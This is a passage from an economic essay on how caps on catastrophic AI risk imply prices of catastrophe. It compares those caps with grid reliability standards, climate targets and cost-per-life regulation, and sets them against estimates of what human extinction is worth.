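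One difficulty is that the developer's risk is 1 percent only before the toss. Afterwards it is either zero or 2 percent. A regulator who checks each launch against the cap would have to block the full release, however the developer came to choose it. For the lottery to work, the regulator would have to approve the toss in advance and then allow a launch at twice the permitted risk. Schmid and colleagues' vehicle has the same problem, because on about a third of its journeys it sets off with a policy that succeeds only 51.72 percent of the time, below the required 60 percent.

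Averages are easier to accept when the same choice comes up many times. A company planning a thousand delivery routes could mix two policies and come close to the expected failure rate, but nobody can repeat a launch after human extinction. Schmid and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their formulation suits a system that returns to its starting state after each run and repeats the task infinitely often.

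The lottery also has little appeal to anyone who holds the price it implies. Someone who valued catastrophe at exactly $500 trillion would be indifferent between keeping the existing system, making the full release, and running the lottery. At any other valuation, one of the first two options would be strictly better than the lottery, so only someone bound by the cap has a reason to mix them.

Dividing the period between the options could sometimes achieve the same blend without a coin toss. Whether it can depends on whether the danger comes from using a model or from each step to a stronger one, a distinction Gan draws. If the danger and the benefit both build up steadily with use, the developer could run the full system for slightly less than half the period and the existing system for the rest, gaining nearly $15 trillion at a risk of 1 percent. But if the danger comes from the act of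 release, even a short run would carry the whole 2 percent risk, and the limited release would again be the best permitted choice.

### Separate caps have separate prices

Even when every decision is yes or no, a cap that applies to each project separately does not imply a single price for catastrophe. Suppose a regulator applies a 1 percent cap to every project. A project worth $1 billion with a 0.9 percent risk may go ahead, which implies a price of at most $111 billion per catastrophe. A project worth $10 trillion with a 1.1 percent risk may not go ahead, which implies a price of at least $909 trillion. That is more than 8,000 times the maximum implied by the first project, so no one with a single valuation of catastrophe would make both decisions.

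The implied price of a catastrophe depends on how much the project is worth. Among projects that are all worth B, a cap of ε permits the same ones as an expected-value rule that prices a catastrophe at B/ε. Under a 1 percent cap, that price is $100 billion for projects worth $1 billion and $1,000 trillion for projects worth $10 trillion. The regulator therefore acts as if a catastrophe would be 10,000 times worse if the larger project caused it, although the same people might die in either case.

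Ten of the small projects could each pass the cap. If their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about 8.6 percent, for $10 billion in total benefits. The regulator would accept this while rejecting a project with $10 trillion in benefits and a 1.1 percent risk.

The result also depends on what counts as one project. Suppose the company with the $10 trillion project splits it into two parts, each worth $5 trillion with a 0.55 percent risk. Each part passes the cap, though together they bring the same benefits and almost exactly the same risk as the original project, which failed it. An expected-value rule would treat the parts and the whole almost the same, because the expected losses add up. But a regulator can apply a cap to each project without estimating its benefits, which companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

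### One cap on total risk

The inconsistency largely disappears if all the projects share one allowance. Suppose five projects share a total risk allowance of 2 percent. The regulator ranks them by benefit per unit of risk, which is the break-even price B/p, and approves them in that order until the allowance runs out.

| Benefit | Risk | Break-even price | With a 1 percent cap on each project | With a 2 percent cap on the total |
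|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1.1 percent | $909 trillion | Refused | Accepted |
| $3 trillion | 0.4 percent | $750 trillion | Accepted | Accepted |
| $2 trillion | 0.5 percent | $400 trillion | Accepted | Accepted |
| $1 trillion | 0.5 percent | $200 trillion | Accepted | Refused |
| $1 billion | 0.9 percent | $111 billion | Accepted | Refused |

The separate caps allow about $6 trillion of benefits at a total risk of 2.3 percent, while the shared cap allows $15 trillion at 2 percent. The shared cap also implies a range of prices for catastrophe. Every accepted project breaks even when catastrophe is valued at $400 trillion or more, and every refused one at $200 trillion or less, so any valuation between the two leads to the same five decisions. Everett's argument then shows that no other selection within the allowance brings more benefits. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*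 (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) showed that selecting public projects is equivalent to other problems of this kind, including dividing bundles of goods efficiently.

Adding up the risks slightly overstates the total. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the three accepted projects carry independent risks, their combined risk is 1.99 percent, so a regulator who adds the risks is being cautious.

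The ranking can still fail when a project's risk is too large for the allowance. With a total cap of 1 percent, the $10 trillion project ranks first but doesn't fit. The best permitted selection is the $3 trillion and $2 trillion projects, with a combined risk of 0.9 percent. Accepting the $2 trillion project implies a price of at most $400 trillion, and refusing the $10 trillion project implies a price of at least $909 trillion, so once again no single price is consistent with the choice. The resulting gap can't exceed the benefit of the first project on the list that doesn't fit. The gap would hardly matter among hundreds of small projects, but among a handful of very large AI systems it could be most of the benefits at stake.

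Engineers already allocate risk in this way. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the permitted probability of failure as a limited resource and divides it among the constraints on a system to minimise the objective function. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) divides it among several vehicles. In one example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire, and the loss of either would end the mission. Both work better at low altitude, where the risk is greater, but the tanker gains more from flying low, so the best plan sends it low and keeps the reconnaissance aircraft high.

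A simulated market finds the right division of the risk allowance among vehicles. A coordinator announces a price of risk, and each vehicle's planner calculates how much risk it would buy at that price. The coordinator raises the price if total demand exceeds the allowance and lowers it if demand falls short. In a test with eight vehicles, Ono and Williams's version took 37.5 seconds on average, against 318.5 seconds for a central planner. Their guarantee that the process settles on a price requires total demand to change continuously. All-or-nothing projects can violate that condition. With the five projects and a total cap of 1 percent, demand is zero at any price above $909 trillion and jumps to 1.1 percent just below that price, so it never equals the allowance.

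### Caps on each AI company

Some proposals for AI would set a cap for each company, which would give each company its own implied price of catastrophe. Suppose two companies can adjust their risk in small steps. The larger one has the square-root curve, with benefits of $1,000 trillion × √ε, and the smaller one's benefits are a tenth as large at every level of risk. If each has a cap of 1 percent, the larger company produces $100 trillion in benefits and the smaller produces $10 trillion. Their implied prices of catastrophe are $5 quadrillion and $500 trillion, respectively.

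If the companies could trade permitted risk under a shared allowance of 2 percent, the larger one would end up with about 1.98 percent and the smaller one with 0.02 percent. Total benefits would rise from $110 trillion to $142 trillion, and both companies would face the same price, about $3.6 quadrillion per catastrophe. A regulator might still prefer separate caps, because trading would let one company take almost twice the risk that a separate cap allows.

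A shared cap is also harder to administer, because the companies' risks may overlap. The total of nearly 10 percent for ten companies at 1 percent each assumes that their risks are independent. If all ten would fail together because of the same flaw, the total is only 1 percent. Only the risk that a company adds to the others' total counts against the shared allowance, and that amount can change whenever another company changes its plans.

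Under separate caps, a new company adds another 1 percent of permitted risk. Under a shared cap, it has to compete for the existing allowance, which raises the price of catastrophe for every company.

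## How implied prices are recovered from safety limits in other fields

Power grids, climate policy and safety regulation had risk limits before anyone proposed them for AI, and economists have calculated the prices those limits imply. The grid is the easiest place to start because electricity shortages are common enough to study and their costs are small enough to value in money.

### Electricity shortages

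Electricity planners limit the loss of load expectation, the average number of hours a year in which they expect demand to exceed supply. Britain's limit is three hours. No country builds enough power stations to get through every cold evening and every run of breakdowns, because the last few stations would hardly ever operate. The limit is on expected hours rather than a probability, but the implied price can be recovered the same way.

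The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) derives the limit from two figures. New capacity costs £47.18 per kilowatt per year, the yearly cost of a gas turbine that runs only at peak times. The value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of going without electricity they wanted, is £16,950 per megawatt-hour, or £16.95 per kilowatt-hour. One more kilowatt of capacity supplies one more kilowatt-hour in every hour of shortage. If there are H such hours a year, it saves customers £16.95 × H. Building more is worthwhile until the saving falls to the cost:

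16.95 × H = 47.18, so H ≈ 2.78 hours.

That became the three-hour standard. The value of lost load came from a survey that asked households and small businesses what payment they would accept for an outage and what they would pay to avoid one. The government used the first answers, which were higher. The value was £10,290 per megawatt-hour for households alone and £35,490 for small businesses. Combining these with low and high costs of capacity gives standards from 0.9 to 6.4 hours.

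Dividing the cost of capacity by the permitted hours gives the implied price of a lost megawatt-hour. At £47.18 per kilowatt and three hours, that price is about £15,700, which matches the surveyed value apart from rounding. Britainicalculated its limit from the surveyed value, so the match is not evidence that the survey was accurate. Other European countries use the same method and arrive at very different limits. Elia (2024), the Belgian grid operator, lists limits from 0.99 hours in Sweden to 15 hours in Czechia. If capacity cost the same in both countries, Sweden's implied price would be about 15 times Czechia's.

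The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) concludes that British officials' "revealed preferences" since 2014 have been for more security than the three-hour standard requires. *Winter Outlook 2025–26*, from the national system operator NESO, forecast less than 0.1 hours of shortage. *Capacity Market reset*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that the government still puts the net cost of new capacity at £49 per kilowatt per year. Dividing £49 per kilowatt by 0.1 hours gives £490,000 per megawatt-hour, almost 14 times the highest surveyed value. But that would be a shadow price only if officials had bought the last kilowatt at £49 to cut the expected shortage from slightly more than 0.1 hours to slightly less. With that much spare capacity, the three-hour limit is slack, so its shadow price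 is zero.

The panel also found that the standard and the survey cover different events. In Britain an hour counts as lost load once the operator has to start emergency measures, such as lowering the voltage, which most customers would never notice. The survey valued actual disconnections. The standard therefore permits three hours of something much milder than the events people priced, so the price it implies for a disconnection must be higher than £15,700. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with AI by comparing the price implied by a cap on any loss of control with a valuation of extinction.

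### One day in ten years

North American electricity planners have for decades aimed for no more than one day of shortage in ten years, a standard set without putting a price on shortages. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, traced references to the standard back to the 1940s. The only justification they found was that it roughly matched the reliability customers were used to.

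The one-day-in-ten-years standard also has two meanings. Some planners read "one day" as 24 hours of shortage in a decade, or 2.4 hours a year. Most read it as one event in a decade, however short, which came to about 0.3 hours a year on the 40,000-megawatt system that Carden and colleagues simulated. At their assumed capacity cost of $100 per kilowatt per year, the two readings imply prices that differ by a factor of eight.

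| Standard | Hours of shortage a year | Yearly cost of a kilowatt | Implied price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, three hours | 3 | £47.18 | £15,700 |
| US, 24 hours in ten years | 2.4 | $100 | $41,700 |
| US, one event in ten years | 0.3 | $100 | $333,000 |

Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) also used a survey, and put the value of lost load in Texas at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour. Planners there now use that figure, according to *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state. The looser reading of the American rule implies a value close to this, while the stricter reading implies one more than nine times as high. Pfeifenberger (2019), in *Capacity Markets and Wholesale Market Outcomes*, similarly concluded that the rule implies a value about ten times the economic cost of outages.

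ERCOT's *Results Table Legend* (2023) also gives a direct measurement of the slope on each side of the Texas limit, by comparing simulated grids with different amounts of new capacity. Going from one event in five years to one in ten costs $56,360 for each megawatt-hour of shortage avoided, and going from one in ten to one in fifteen costs $252,922. By the earlier bracketing argument for trade-off curves with only a few known points, anyone who stops at one in ten must value avoiding a megawatt-hour of shortage at between those two figures, both of which are above the official $35,000.

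All these prices are probably too high, because they attribute the whole cost of a power station to the shortages it prevents. A new station also saves money when there is no shortage, by replacing old oil-fired turbines and emergency purchases from neighbouring grids. In simulations by Carden and colleagues, the cheapest reserve margin (spare capacity as a share of peak demand) was 9 percent if they counted only lost load and 12 percent if they counted all costs. They cite the California crisis of 2000–2001 to show how small a share of the total lost load can be. The state cut off about 8,000 megawatt-hours of demand, worth $80 million at $10,000 each, while the whole crisis cost an estimated $50 billion. If a station recovers $60 of its $100 yearly cost through other savings (an invented figure), the stricter American reading implies $133,000 per megawatt-hour instead of $333,000. The price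 implied by an AI cap needs the same correction if the safety work the cap requires has other benefits, such as making the product more reliable.

A policy can imply an extreme price without being expensive. Pfeifenberger reports that meeting the one-in-ten rule in Texas would raise the total cost of the electricity system by 1 percent. Total cost barely changes near the cheapest reserve margin, so planners can exceed that margin by a good deal, and imply a price ten times the surveyed one, without customers losing much. With AI, the forgone benefits could be proportionally far larger, and the same ratio of prices would then mean a serious loss.

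The choice of unit can mislead too. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* put the value at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, close to the £23,575 that the older survey gives in 2025 prices. Customers minded losing power more in winter than in summer, but the value per megawatt-hour was lower in winter because people use more electricity then, so the larger loss is divided among more units.

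### Temperature targets

A target of keeping global warming below 2°C with at least 66 percent probability caps the probability of exceeding 2°C at 34 percent. Much of the uncertainty is about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and scientists expect to learn more about it. *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* (Schmidt, Lorenz, Held and Kriegler, 2011) showed that this prospect of learning creates problems for a fixed cap.

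An invented example shows why. Suppose climate sensitivity is equally likely to be low, middling or high. Staying below 2°C costs nothing if sensitivity is low, 2 percent of consumption if it is middling and 9 percent if it is high. The target is to stay below 2°C with a probability of two thirds. If nobody will find out the sensitivity in time, the government spends 2 percent, which is enough in two of the three cases.

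If scientists discover the sensitivity before the government spends anything, and the target still applies afterwards, the government will have to spend nothing, 2 percent or 9 percent, an average of 3.7 percent. Learning the sensitivity first raises the policy's average cost, so a government bound by the target would pay the scientists not to find out. If no policy could keep warming below 2°C in the high case, the target would be impossible to meet once scientists discovered that the sensitivity was high.

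The government could avoid this problem by applying the cap only once, before the discovery. It would plan to spend 2 percent in the middle case and nothing in the high case, which keeps the overall chance of success at two thirds. But if the high case occurred, the government would have to follow that plan even though it was certain to miss the target, much as a regulator who approved a coin toss would have to allow the risky launch that followed.

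Cost-risk analysis replaces the cap with a penalty for exceeding the target. In the example without learning, the government will spend 2 percent of consumption only if the penalty is between 6 and 21 percent. It would spend nothing if the penalty were lower, and 9 percent to be sure of meeting the target if it were higher. With a penalty of 8 percent, a government that learns the sensitivity is high accepts the penalty, since avoiding it would cost 9 percent. The chance of exceeding 2°C is still one in three, but average spending falls from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. With a penalty of 12 percent, the government would spend the 9 percent and never exceed the target. Learning reduces the average total of spending and penalties from 4.7 to 3.3 percent in the first case and from 6 to 3.7 percent in the second. More information can't make the government worse off by its own reckoning, because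 it can always ignore what it learns and keep its old plan.

Neubersch, Held and Otto applied the method to a full model of the economy and climate in *Operationalizing Climate Targets under Learning* (2014). They measured the risk in degree-years, so that a world half a degree over the target for ten years counts as five. The model then maximised

expected welfare − β × expected degree-years above 2°C.

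To find β, they first assumed no learning and adjusted the penalty until the best policy kept warming below 2°C with a probability of exactly 66 percent, as the official target demands. They then kept β fixed and allowed learning. β is thus a price implied by the target, and it can still be used when new information would make the target unworkable. With this penalty, they estimated that learning the climate sensitivity in 2015 would be worth between 0.15 and 0.66 percent of consumption every year and could cut the expected cost of reducing emissions by about a third.

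Neubersch and colleagues charged for the amount of overshoot because, under a flat charge for crossing 2°C, a government that knew it would cross would face no extra charge for further warming. It would then stop cutting emissions in exactly the worlds where the climate was most sensitive. The simulated fishing fleet that took the last fish once a collapse looked likely had the same incentive. To remove it, they ruled out any penalty whose marginal rate shrinks as the overshoot grows. Because the charge depends on the size of the overshoot, β is no longer a price per catastrophe. It reproduces the probability in the target but not necessarily the same path of emissions, since the cap does not depend on how far warming exceeds 2°C.

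### Cost per life saved

Safety regulation has produced the widest spread of implied prices. In *A Review of the Record* (1986), John Morrall, an economist at the US Office of Management and Budget, divided the cost of each of 44 rules by the number of deaths it would prevent. His figures ran from $100,000 per life for safer steering columns in cars to $72 billion, or 720,000 times as much, for a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces.

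Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected many more estimates in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, this time per year of life saved. Of 587 interventions, some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, saving one year of life through toxin control costs as much as saving 147 years through medical care.

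Economists used such figures to argue that equalising the price of saving a life across programmes would save more lives at no extra cost. Money would move from the most expensive programmes to the cheapest until another dollar saved as many people in one as in the other. The same reasoning favours a shared risk allowance over a separate cap for each project. Tengs and John Graham, in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), looked at 185 interventions costing $21.4 billion a year and calculated that a better allocation of the same money would prevent about 60,000 more deaths annually.

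A yes-or-no decision on a rule only sets a bound on the implied price of a life, so a spread in cost per life saved doesn't by itself show that anyone was inconsistent. A government that valued a life at $10 million would adopt one rule at $100,000 per life saved and another at $9 million. It contradicts itself only if it also rejects a rule that costs less per life saved than one it accepts. Testing for inconsistency therefore requires knowing which of the rules in Morrall's table a government adopted, which the law professor Lisa Heinzerling checked.

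In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), Heinzerling pointed out that many of the most expensive rules in Morrall's table had never taken effect. Dropping a rule because it costs too much per life saved shows restraint, yet the table was commonly cited as evidence that regulators spend without limit. Morrall had also replaced some agencies' estimates of risk with much lower ones, which raised the cost per life saved in proportion. He counted only deaths, so the table gave rules no credit for also preventing illness or protecting wildlife.

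Her other main objection was to discounting. Morrall treated a life saved in the future as worth less than one saved now, using a discount rate of 10 percent a year. This hardly changes the cost per life of a rule about steering columns, but cancers often appear decades after exposure. At that rate, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about a seventeenth of a death prevented today. With that delay, a rule that costs $5 million per life before discounting would appear in the table at $87 million. This assumption was much of the reason that rules on toxic substances looked so expensive.

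Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman later made a similar complaint about the 60,000 deaths, in *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement* (2002). Most of the environmental measures in the study behind that figure had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to redirect. Politicians had been citing the figure as the number of deaths caused by environmental regulation, which the study didn't show.

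Morrall answered in *Saving Lives* (2003) with a new list of 76 rules, all of them final. The cost per life saved still varied very widely, and rules against accidents still tended to cost far less per life than rules against toxic substances. Discounting also has a serious defence, which Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin gave in 1983 when they showed that anyone who discounts costs but not lives will always prefer to wait. If money earns 5 percent a year, postponing a programme for a year can save 5 percent more people, and the same argument will apply again next year.

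The evidence supports Heinzerling on the most famous numbers, and it supports the economists' claim that large differences remain. A hundredfold or greater difference between two programmes is hard to explain away. But a figure such as $72 billion depends largely on the risk estimate and discount rate used to calculate it, so it is weak evidence of how anyone values a life.

### What carries over to an unrepeatable catastrophe

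An analyst can calculate an implied price for an AI catastrophe by dividing a cap's cost by how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe, even if the catastrophe has never happened. The reduction in probability is hard to estimate. Even grid planners, who can base simulations on decades of weather and thousands of generator breakdowns, struggle with extreme events. ESIG's *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024), a report from an association of grid engineers, warns that the rarest shortages are too rare for reliable probabilities. It recommends calculating averages but also testing the grid against particular disasters, such as a long cold spell with little gas. AI forecasters have no record of catastrophes to use. If one thinks a cap removes one percentage point of risk and another thinks it removes a hundredth of a point, their implied prices will differ a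 hundredfold. The prices in Morrall's table similarly changed when he revised the agencies' risk estimates.

Experience also lets people correct a bad standard. Customers who have sat through power cuts can say what they would pay to avoid another, and planners can loosen a limit for a few years and see whether people complain. Regulators can count how many drivers a rule about steering columns saves. A cap on the risk of human extinction can't be corrected this way, because nobody would be left to revise it after an extinction.

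Of the three fields, climate policy is the closest to AI, since there is only one planet and nobody has yet lived through several degrees of warming. Its lesson about learning also applies to AI. Suppose a government sets a cap of 1 percent, and new research then shows that every available option, including a halt in its own country, carries at least a 3 percent risk because of developers elsewhere. No option would meet the cap, so it would give no guidance on which to choose, but a price calibrated to the cap before the research came out would still rank them.

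The climate researchers' other method, charging by the degree, is harder to apply to AI risk. It would work for catastrophes that vary in size, such as by the number of people killed. ESIG's point that the damage from outages grows faster than their size probably holds for these catastrophes too. For outages, the Texas Administrative Code addresses this by limiting the length and depth of shortages as well as their frequency. Extinction does not vary in size, so it needs a single price.

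## What human extinction is worth on standard valuations

To judge the price a cap puts on extinction, we need a valuation that doesn't come from the cap. The simplest is the value of a statistical life (VSL) multiplied by the number of people alive. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion in July 2026. At about $10 million per life, a round figure for American policy, the total is $82 quadrillion.

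DOT adjusts the American figure each year for prices and real incomes, which has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The 2025 figure would bring the total to $116 quadrillion. EPA has stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, saying its estimates are too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency still counts the costs of regulation, which are uncertain too.

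Most people are much poorer than Americans and would pay less to lower their risk of death. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World* (2026) puts average output at $13,631 per person in 2024, about 16 percent of the American level of roughly $85,000. If the VSL is proportional to income, the world average is about $1.6 million and the total is $13 quadrillion. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a higher world average of $2.7 million in 2022 dollars, partly because it starts from studies in many countries instead of the American figure. That would make the total $22 quadrillion.

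The proportional rule is uncertain. The OECD recommends it as the default but also suggests testing a steeper relationship for poorer countries, in which a 1 percent difference in income changes the VSL by 1.5 percent. Applying that relationship all the way from American to average world income would lower the total to about $5 quadrillion. There is little direct evidence on which relationship is right. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies across 172 low- and middle-income countries, several with significant limitations.

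Scaling by income also counts an American's death about six times as much as the average person's. This weighting makes sense for a government deciding how much of its citizens' own money to spend on their safety, but it is harder to defend when a company in a rich country imposes a risk on everyone. Both the $82 quadrillion and the $13 quadrillion estimates are therefore worth keeping.

### A value for small risks, applied to everyone at once

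Nobody could pay either sum. $82 quadrillion is more than 700 years of world output, which is about $112 trillion a year. But the figure is a rate for valuing small changes in risk, and the amounts for such changes are affordable. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $8.2 trillion, or $1,000 per person. At the world-income VSL, the same cut would be worth about $160 per person.

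The rate becomes less reliable as the risks grow. EPA applies it to regulations that typically lower a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. At $10 million per life, removing a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people have. As a risk grows, people who must pay to remove it eventually offer less per unit of risk, because they run out of money. If they are instead paid to accept the risk, they probably demand more per unit as it grows, and many would refuse any sum for certain death. A company that launches a dangerous system imposes a new risk on people, so it seems fairer to use the larger amount, which is what they would demand to accept it.

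An experiment also suggests that the VSL may not carry over to risks far smaller than those on the job. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks*, discuss how people responded when asked to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and an offer of $220,000 to swallow one. Anyone who refuses values their own life at $220 trillion or more, at least 22 million times the usual VSL. Blasco and Chichilnisky argue that ordinary risk aversion can't explain the answers. However, the choice was imaginary, and people may not grasp a one-in-a-billion chance.

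A separate difficulty is that everyone would die together. The workers whose wages underlie the American VSL took dangerous jobs knowing that their families and cities would outlive them. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), this matters only to people who care about someone besides themselves. If a person faces a yearly chance m of dying alone and a yearly chance M that humanity dies out, the chance of surviving any given year is (1 − m)(1 − M), so an entirely selfish person treats the two risks alike. If everyone were selfish, multiplying the VSL by the number of people alive would value extinction correctly. But extinction is worse than the sum of the separate deaths for anyone who cares about descendants, because a family can outlast individual deaths by having more children and cannot outlast extinction.

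### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) uses the VSL to answer that question. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP while facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison also doesn't give a price per death prevented. That would require knowing how many deaths the lost output prevented, and 0.3 percent is close to the share of Americans who died anyway.

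In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, extinction happens with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If u(c) is the utility of consumption, V the utility of the rest of the person's life and β a discount factor, the person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

At the best x, the utility lost by spending another dollar on safety equals the utility gained from a better chance of survival:

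u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

This is the first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c),

where s is the share of income spent on safety. The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in units of current consumption. For a cautious estimate, Jones takes 0.01 for η and 1 percent for the risk. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The product is

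0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

The full model's baseline assumes that safety work can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones reports that the best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent across the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

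These shares are too high for a VSL of $10 million. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, but at that VSL, cutting risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person. The discrepancy comes from the units in Jones's draft of March 2025. One unit in the model is ten years of income, so a life worth about 180 years of consumption should be entered as about 18 units. The draft enters it as about 180, which makes the baseline value of a life about $100 million.

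With consistent units, the baseline would justify no spending. Spending a full year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000, and even the first and most effective dollars would return less than they cost. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent would fall to about 0.2 percent a year. Jones's simpler figure of $100,000 per person for removing a 1 percent risk still holds, and equals about 6 percent of GDP a year for twenty years. But that is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Whether to spend close to that much depends on how effective safety work is, which doesn't affect the value of preventing extinction.

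### Governments and ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Cheaper safety work easily passes the test. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

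Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, which is below 9 billion. If Americans were as likely to die as anyone else, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value these at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. That is well above the cost, even without counting the deaths prevented outside the United States.

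The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which rests on their judgement. If the package lowered the risk by only 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail this version of the test. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which makes the benefits over 20 times the cost with an $11.8 million VSL and a 3 percent discount rate.

### People not yet born

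About 80 percent of the years of life that Shulman and Thornley's package would save for Americans belong to people already alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the VSL doesn't measure the value of their lives.

Jones includes future people by adding a term to V. This version has one future generation, as large as the present population, and counts each of its members twice as much as a living person, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a typical 40-year-old. The loss from extinction is then three times as large. The best spending share in the draft rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent, though both figures have the same problem with units. Valuing everyone alive at the American VSL and tripling the total gives $246 quadrillion.

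Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is especially important, count many more generations. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), stress that trillions of people may live if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley set out the argument that the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better, other things equal. A trillion future people at $10 million each would be worth $10,000 quadrillion, more than 120 times the figure for everyone alive. Some population estimates are far larger. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh, in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), cites one of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived.

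Discounting can remove nearly all of this value. At 5 percent a year, a life 500 years from now counts for about one 39-billionth of a life today, so 8 billion people living then would count for less than one person now. Leigh points out in an Australian Treasury lecture that, at the same rate, Christopher Columbus counts for more than everyone now alive.

One good reason to discount future lives is that humanity may not last. Growiec and Prettner show that for a family of constant size, with no other reason to prefer the present, the discount rate equals M, the yearly risk of extinction. The future is then worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing if M is 0.1 percent, and 100 years if M is 1 percent. A world facing many other dangers therefore loses less if AI destroys it, and people who believe the world is more dangerous gain less by removing any one danger. Growiec and Prettner call this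 a paradox, but it weakens if the dangers are temporary, because humanity could then expect a long future once they had passed.

Other critics deny that creating happy people is a benefit. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people who die, but never being born harms nobody, so the total stays at $82 quadrillion, or $13 quadrillion at world incomes. Leigh finds this hard to accept because people try to be good ancestors and hope that others will build on their work. But these hopes belong to people alive today, so even someone with a person-affecting view could give them some weight.

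Average utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by average wellbeing instead of the total, might seem to make the size of the future irrelevant. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) argues that it often doesn't. Suppose Z people or other beings exist whatever we do, including everyone in the past, with average wellbeing z. If F future people with average wellbeing f join them, the overall average rises by

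F(f − z)/(Z + F).

When Z is much larger than F, this is close to F(f − z)/Z, so doubling the number of future people nearly doubles the gain. Average utilitarians should then care a great deal about a large future, provided its people live better than the background population. If future people would live worse than the background population, extinction would raise the average.

Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds that a government which treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would remove it. They also criticise Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) for counting future people when calculating a project's cost-effectiveness and then comparing the result with the thresholds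 of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Voters accepted those thresholds for policies that benefit the living, and most would not accept the spending that the same thresholds would justify if trillions of future people also counted.

That is a good reason for governments to begin with living people. It shows that public policy can't count future people in full without losing public support, but it doesn't show that they have no value.

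### Mass death

If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, 820 million people, multiplying the deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL) would put the loss at $8.2 quadrillion, or $1.3 quadrillion with the VSL adjusted to world incomes. This method is right if each death does the same harm however many others die. The method is a reasonable approximation for a plane crash, because life elsewhere continues much as before.

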